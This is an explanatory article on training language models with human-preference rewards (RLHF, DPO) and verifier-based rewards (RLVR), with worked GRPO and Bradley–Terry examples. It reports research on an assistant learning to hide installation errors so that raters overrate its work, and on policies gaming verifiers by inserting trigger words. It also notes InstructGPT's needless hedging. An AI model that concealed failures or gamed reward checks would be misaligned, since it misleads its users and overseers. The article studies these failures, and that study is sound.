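# Learning from Human Preferences and Learning from Verifiable Correctness in AI Training

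## How a score trains a language model

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build one in two broad phases. Pretraining adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions or writes software. In much of post-training now, the model produces an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

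In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on records of which answers people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier that checks whether an answer is correct, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a program that checks proofs. The rest of the training process is nearly the same in both.

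### Pretraining, imitation and reinforcement

Pretraining works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model handles as units. The model's probability for a passage is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it, and training raises that product for the passages in the data. The result is a base model, which continues text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

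*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The paper pointed out that a base model is trained to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. People (or stronger models) write answers to a set of prompts, and training continues with the same next-token objective on those answers alone. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the limits of imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to copy, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write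 an ideal one. The training data also contains no bad answers, so the model isn't shown which responses to avoid.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The vocabulary comes from older work on game-playing programs and robots. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A response is one complete answer, which most methods treat as a single action. The reward is the number a response receives, and training raises the average reward. In current practice, the boundaries between training stages have blurred. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a "mid-training" stage that already trains the model on worked reasoning and overlaps heavily with supervised fine-tuning.

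### One update, with numbers

Most of these algorithms are policy gradient methods. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that each update takes the direction of parameter change that would make a given response more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good that response was. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

That number is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on that prompt. Without a baseline, if every reward were positive, training would make every sampled response more likely, including the bad ones. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the baseline with an extra network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the extra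 network and uses the average reward of several sampled answers to the same prompt.

Take a prompt from Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77. Suppose the policy answers eight times, three of the answers end in 77 and score 1, and the other five score 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean, is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

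- right answer: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

Every token in a response is given the response's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the three right answers, with weight 1.29, and lowers the probability of each token in the five wrong ones, with weight 0.77. The total weights in each direction are equal, since 3 × 1.29 and 5 × 0.77 are both about 3.9. The update reinforces a sloppy step in a right answer as much as a good one, because the score depends only on the result.

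How far the probabilities move depends on the step size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses a policy with just one parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly. In its example, the update adds 0.484 times the step size to the log-odds, so a step size of 0.1 raises the policy's chance of being right from 37.5% to 38.6%. A real model uses the same billions of parameters for every prompt, so an update on one sum also shifts the answers to others. GRPO also clips its updates, as PPO does. With the common limit of 0.2, a token in a right answer that started at probability 0.30 stops contributing to that batch's updates once its probability passes 0.36.

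Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation, here 0.484, also sets the strength of the whole group's update. The update is strongest when half the answers are right. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is a common problem in practice. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that about 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about two in three groups provide no training signal.

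DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same score. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. With the division, a lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes training with both changes.

### The price of moving away

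Unchecked, such updates would keep shifting probability towards whatever scores highest. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. To compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one divides the probability of each response under the policy by its probability under the reference, takes the logarithm, and averages over the responses the policy produces. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

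*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting model. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so its scores mean little once the policy's responses become too different. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

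The objective has an exact best solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The first starts at probability 0.8 and scores 0, the second starts at 0.2 and scores 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight stays at 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8. The second answer's weight becomes 0.2 × exp(2), about 1.48. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.28, gives new probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

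The 0.65 solution is a compromise between raising the reward and limiting the penalty for changing the policy. Its average reward is 0.65 and its penalty is 0.24, for a net of 0.41. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.2 with no penalty. Moving all the probability to the second answer gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.80, so the net is also 0.20. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving probability. The second answer ends up with a probability above 0.999 at β = 0.1, but only 0.23 at β = 5.

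The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π\*), where π\* is the formula's distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the mathematics to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

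An answer that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, however large its reward. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because only the differences between rewards matter.

Rafailov and colleagues state the formula for any reward function, so it does not depend on where the reward came from. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) made use of this by keeping the RLHF objective, including its penalty, and replacing the reward model with a function that gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO has also been used with both kinds of reward. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model, and DeepSeek later ran the algorithm with rule-based checks. The two approaches differ in the source of the reward. The formula also does not account for whether a reward is deserved. A flattering answer that a reward model overrates by one point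 gets the same boost, exp(1/β), as a correct answer that earns one point from an answer key.

Practice has diverged more than theory on how strongly to penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose reasoning rewards came from rules, set it at 0.001. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, and *Olmo 3* drops the penalty as "common practice". One plausible reason is that the penalty was largely there to protect a fallible reward model, and a sound answer key needs less protection. It still needs some protection, however. Lambert and colleagues found that as their models moved further from the starting point, average scores across other tests usually fell, even when a verifier supplied the reward.

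A penalty can also restrain the model less than its β suggests if the reference is updated during training. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in its R1 project, it replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. In the two-answer example, applying the formula again from 0.65 raises the second answer's probability to 0.93. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate over repeated rounds of GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards settles above the reference model's.

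### A short history

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought learning from comparisons to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula.

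Researchers then applied the method to text, first to match a style and to summarise. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to general instructions, in three steps that became the standard recipe: fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, fit a reward model to comparisons, then use PPO to optimise the language model against the reward model. Forty contractors supplied the labels. They preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

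Training on verifiable correctness developed alongside training on human preferences. Several projects in 2022 and 2023 used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning, and others used the results of running code. *Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) in November 2024. Lambert recalls that the team nearly called it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic, where each problem has one true answer, but it fits code less well because many different correct programs can pass the same test.

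By then OpenAI had released a preview of o1. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of this kind of training. R1 followed in January 2025 with a published method and downloadable weights, and much of the industry soon adopted the approach. R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned only from rule-based rewards. The finished R1 reintroduced preference-based reward models for general requests.

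### Two meanings of "alignment"

Writers on both methods do not always mean the same thing by "alignment". Ouyang and colleagues mean that a model acts as the user intends, which includes following explicit instructions and meeting unstated expectations such as truthfulness. They write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

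Elsewhere, "alignment" covers more or less any training after pretraining. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it referred to a "post-training alignment process". LIMA, a 2023 paper discussed in the RLHF Book, argued that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that "alignment" teaches it which formats to use with people.

In that wider sense, a model trained on arithmetic problems with an answer key has undergone alignment. However, a high score on those problems does not show whether the model does what its users want.

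## Human preference as a training signal

A preference label records that a person, or a model used in place of a person, chose one response over another to the same prompt. It includes no score or reason. RLHF turns many of these choices into a reward. This makes sense if raters can see what makes a response good, if developers can combine the choices of different raters, and if choices reveal what people value. Researchers have objected to each of these assumptions.

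### From choices to scores

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. This gathered comparisons quickly, because a ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects choices to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a person choosing the first response over the second is

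P(first chosen) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the model predicts that people choose the first response 69% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give 69% again, because only the gap matters. A single score therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

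A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of this loss over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose the first response and 1.17 if they chose the second. A surprising label also has a stronger effect on the scores. The expected choice widens the gap between them with a gradient of size 0.31, while the unexpected choice narrows it with a gradient of size 0.69. If many people judged this pair and 69% chose the first response, these effects would cancel out at a gap of 0.8.

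Real datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons. The reward model therefore has to estimate the size of each gap from similar pairs.

Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The reward models predicted contractors' choices about as well. In a test that divided the contractors into five groups and left one out of training, their accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training and 69.6% for those in the group left out.

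Inconsistent human choices were enough to train a useful assistant. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Both models are long obsolete, but the result showed that a reward built from such choices could greatly change a model's behaviour.

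### Training without a separate reward model

The InstructGPT recipe needs several large networks and constant sampling from the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference labels.

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

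Any policy therefore implies a reward. Responses that have become more likely since training began have a high implied reward, and those that have become less likely have a low one. The awkward term is Z, which is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards, so Z cancels. This leaves

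P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β × log(new/old for chosen) − β × log(new/old for rejected))

DPO puts this probability into the same loss that a reward model uses, and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. In the earlier example with two answers, β was 0.5, and the best policy changed the answers' probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.35 and 0.65. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × (log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)), or about 1, which matches the difference in reward that produced the shift.

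Each DPO update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model could degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

Liu and colleagues conclude from more recent theory that neither approach is always better. A separate reward model can work better when labels are scarce or when the assumptions about how people choose are wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences in the data. Both learn from the same labels, however, so any problems with the labels affect DPO too.

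### What raters can see

Random mistakes by raters tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but mistakes that many raters make for the same reason do not. These shared mistakes are likely when raters can't see part of the work.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while a rater reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

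Suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user gets no warning. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure will value it at −0.5. This is higher than the −1 for a log that shows the error, so training on the rater's labels teaches the assistant to hide errors. The labels discourage hiding errors only if the rater thinks the chance of a concealed failure is above 20%.

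Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better to raters because it makes them overestimate its work more. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If raters assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants to prove it did the job. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

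The paper proves that if a policy is best by the raters' judgement but not in fact, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best in fact but not by their judgement. The proof assumes that the log depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs. The result also covers DPO.

A possible remedy is to model what raters can see and what they believe about what they can't. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the case that still failed, raters with quite different values would have made identical choices, so those values could not have been distinguished with any amount of data. The method also requires knowing each rater's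 beliefs, which is much harder with real people than with simulated ones.

InstructGPT's contractors had a milder version of this problem. They were not the users who had written the prompts and could not see how a response would be used. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

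### One score for many people

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A, and the other 40 choose B because A serves them badly. The reward model's training data contain only the 60 wins for A and 40 for B, so the reward gap that fits best is log(60/40), or about 0.41 in A's favour.

The reward model has correctly learned that a randomly chosen rater will probably pick A, but not how much the choice matters to each person. If each of the 60 people who prefer A gains 1 unit from it and each of the 40 who don't loses 10, A leaves the group worse off by 340 units. If each of the 40 loses only 0.1, A leaves the group better off by 56 units. The labels and the score are the same in both cases.

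The reward model also does not record that there are two groups. It would learn the same gap from 100 people who all found the choice difficult and each picked A 60% of the time.

Training can exaggerate the majority's lead. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer B, and the policy starts out equally likely to give either. β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that starting policy. Under the formula for the best policy, a β of 1 would lead it to give A 60% of the time. At a β of 0.1, it would give A 98% of the time, and the raters who prefer B would almost never get it.

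In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. It is equivalent to a majority vote when there are two options, but can overrule the majority when there are more.

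In a version of the example with a third response, C, the 60 rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B now comes first, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer A to B. Including C let the 40 show how much they disliked A, but it also made the ranking of A and B depend on which other responses happened to be in the dataset.

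Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. This matters more when the labels come from users, who have a stake in the result, than when they come from paid contractors.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers higher when they leave the grants out. This benefits the majority only a little and greatly harms the students who need the grants.

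Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters differ only by random noise that has the same distribution for every response, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. But they prove that, in general, no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone. Average benefit isn't always the right goal either, because people with the most extreme preferences can determine the ranking.

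### Modelling disagreement

One approach is to train the reward model to represent disagreement in the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response. They used a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but they left out which criterion applied to each pair. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

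An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. A model that gave each response a range of scores, and ranked responses by the bottom of that range, made this error in 13% of cases. It picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The reduction in harmful choices came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model's error rate was 32%, higher than the ordinary model's, when it used average scores.

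Other methods record who gave each label. Liu and colleagues describe models that estimate how reliable each rater is, including some from 2026 in which reliability varies with the type of prompt. Other models fit a separate reward for each person or group. These methods can recover the two groups in the example of A and B, given enough labels from each rater. The developer still has to decide whether to serve the average person, each group separately, or the person with the most to lose. Liu and colleagues consider this choice the central difficulty.

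### Measuring how much people care

Another reply is to collect the missing information about how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the problem arises even with a single rater. Nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns both improvements about the same large gap in reward, which gives no guidance to a trained model that has to trade one against the other. They prove that no method using only better-or-worse labels can always find the model that people would like most.

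Whitfill and Slocum observed such trade-offs when they followed 100 test examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended up with a higher loss than at the start.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labelers made more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This test favours the first model, because only that model had trained on amounts. However, Whitfill and Slocum also report that their method scored higher on outside benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which compares chatbots' answers to difficult prompts.

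Payments are less helpful for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, because people differ in how much they can offer. The students who most need a Pell Grant, for example, have the least money. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that person's typical spread, which corrects for wealth but also removes any real difference in how much each person has at stake overall. They present their method as a way to capture the preferences of one party, the developer, rather than to settle conflicts between people.

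A cheaper approach is to infer the strength of a preference from data that developers may already have. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on people's tendency to choose faster when they have a clear preference. Some people are quick at everything, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater. It then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of two responses when the choice between them was faster. In simulations, the method needed only 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

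Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains on language data, where they treated agreement between raters as a sign of a strong preference. That would be misleading in the example of A and B, because a 60–40 split looks like a weak preference even though 40 of the raters care a great deal.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) develops a framework for training reward models on graded labels, which can indicate whether one response is much better or only slightly better than another.

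### Whether choices reveal values

All these methods assume that people have preferences of a definite strength before anyone measures them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a label leaves out the reasons. One rater may choose a response because it is honest, and another may choose the same response because it is polite. Their labels are the same, but they would disagree on a prompt where the honest answer is rude.

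Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Such a person may be unable to say that either option is better, yet not regard them as equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but often it would not. When such raters are forced to choose and split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model treats the options as equal. Asking raters to state a payment would produce a more precise number, but that number would not measure anything if the values have no common scale.

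Preferences also change as people adapt to what is available to them, learn new things and sometimes try to change their own tastes. An assistant could aim for what its user would want with better information, but that doesn't help when a person's values change for reasons other than learning. An assistant that serves only current preferences may end up manipulating those preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can represent what people want reasonably well in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework. People doing these tasks usually know how to weigh quality against cost or correctness against length. Their objection applies mainly to assistants that help a person with many parts of life over a long time.

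The paper also describes labels differently, as judgements of how well a response meets a standard. Raters in RLHF usually answer a narrow question, such as which response follows the instructions better, rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The standard changed even though the contractors' own values presumably stayed the same. The instructions also affected the model in unintended ways. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged so much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

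Pooling labels is easier to defend if they are judgements against a standard, because some disagreements will then be mistakes about what the standard requires. But a majority can make the same mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their labels will probably cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, who also tend to know more about it.

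On this account, it also matters who sets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standard. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers themselves wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

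## Verifiable correctness as a training signal

A verifier is a function V(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a verdict, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, which serves as the reward. It follows a procedure set up before training, whereas a human rater's choice depends partly on written instructions and partly on the rater's own judgement.

Checking for correctness suits some prompts better than others. Every correct response to the question about primes below 20 gives 77 as its final answer. Lambert contrasts such questions with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Some explanations are clearer or more complete than others, but there is no definitive answer to check them against.

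A verifier may misjudge an answer even when a right answer exists. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish the verifier that developers use from an ideal one that makes no mistakes. The ideal verifier is often too expensive or impossible to build, so developers train with a cheaper substitute.

### What a pass establishes

The simplest verifier matches answers against a key. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box. A short program extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. A match doesn't establish that the reasoning was valid or that the key is right.

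Answer matchers rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject correct ones that are written differently from the answer key, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that rule-based matchers accept 86–93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how to find such errors without human judges by rewriting the answer key in a mathematically equivalent form, so that any rejection of the rewrite must be a mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewrites.

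Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Lambert gives the example of testing a Fibonacci function on 0, 1 and 10, for which it should return 0, 1 and 55. Because these tests check only three inputs, a function that gets the seventh number wrong could still earn full reward. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. Tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the replacement tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

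A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If every step passes, the formal statement is proved. A person or program still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a bad translation can make the statement trivial or impossible to prove. One system translated answers into Lean automatically before trying to prove them, and about 15% of the answers it approved were wrong.

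Simulators carry out a response in an artificial environment and record what happens, such as whether a player wins a game or a robot stays upright. Winning in a chess simulator is the same as winning at chess, but success in a robot simulator transfers to a real robot only to the extent that the simulated physics is accurate.

The most flexible kind of verifier is a language model that compares the response with a reference answer. It can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but a pass shows only that the model classified the two as equivalent. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In a different test, a model called AceMath-7B-RM was stricter, accepting only 2% of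 wrong answers but rejecting 39% of right ones.

### Errors that weaken the signal

Let a be the false positive rate, which is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong response. Let b be the false negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A policy that is right with probability p can earn the reward with a right response that the verifier accepts, which has probability p(1 − b), or with a wrong response that it accepts, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding these gives

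expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The first term, a, does not depend on the policy's accuracy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average reward. The factor 1 − a − b (Youden's index, or J) is the average difference in reward between a right response and a wrong one. When a + b is below 1, a more accurate policy gets a higher average reward. When it equals 1, as when rewards are assigned by coin flip, the reward contains no information about correctness. When it is above 1, training favours wrong answers.

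The MATH-500 error rates give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based matcher and 0.50 for the model verifier. Training with either would push a policy towards right answers, as long as the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse what GRPO does under this assumption. In their simplified model, training with a positive J reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. They tested the prediction by adding errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory was less accurate in treating the two types of error as interchangeable. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most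 were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

A KL penalty changes the prediction about final accuracy. In the two-answer example from the first section, β was 0.5, and the probability of the answer that scored 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.65. If J is 0.7, the average gap between the answers' rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.7, and the best policy gives the right answer a probability of only 0.50. Training for longer against the same reference would not raise that probability to 0.65.

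### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a verifier accepts every response that contains a certain word. A response without the word gets an average reward of p, and a response with it gets a reward of 1. Adding the word therefore raises the expected reward by 1 − p, which is largest on the problems the policy is worst at. Once every response contains the word, all the rewards are equal and the policy stops learning to solve the problem.

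Egashira and colleagues introduced verifier errors of this kind while training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python".

Responses with "Certainly" mostly continued with normal arithmetic, while responses with "python" contained code followed by an invented output, because nothing ran the code. Training then reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong sums.

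False negatives did less damage in these experiments. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common symbol for opening a formula, the policy stopped using the symbol and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. It could avoid these rejections and still do the arithmetic correctly.

The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the policy learned to produce more of the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepted. A trigger also has to earn reward reliably for the policy to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

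### Noisy checks for code and mathematics

Experiments with less artificial tasks have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they introduce different errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. They sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers to the same problem. When they did this to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct results. At 30% the loss was 2 points, and from 40% performance dropped substantially. Because the sample was small, the true losses could be a few points larger.

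Reversing the results of a whole group reverses the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign when q is below one half. Reversing the results of individual answers was more harmful, and at a rate of 10% it lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. A group in which every answer fails helps to explain the difference. Reversing the whole group leaves all the rewards equal, so every advantage stays at zero, but reversing one result among eight gives a failed program an advantage of +2.65.

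Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, though each result is from a single run.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems where some or all of the answer keys were wrong answers the model itself had produced. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys increased, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. Modified versions of GRPO, including some designed for noisy rewards, did not recover the loss.

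Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. A wrong answer key instead rewards the same wrong answer every time, and in this case the model was already inclined to give that answer.

Wrong answer keys are common in some real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

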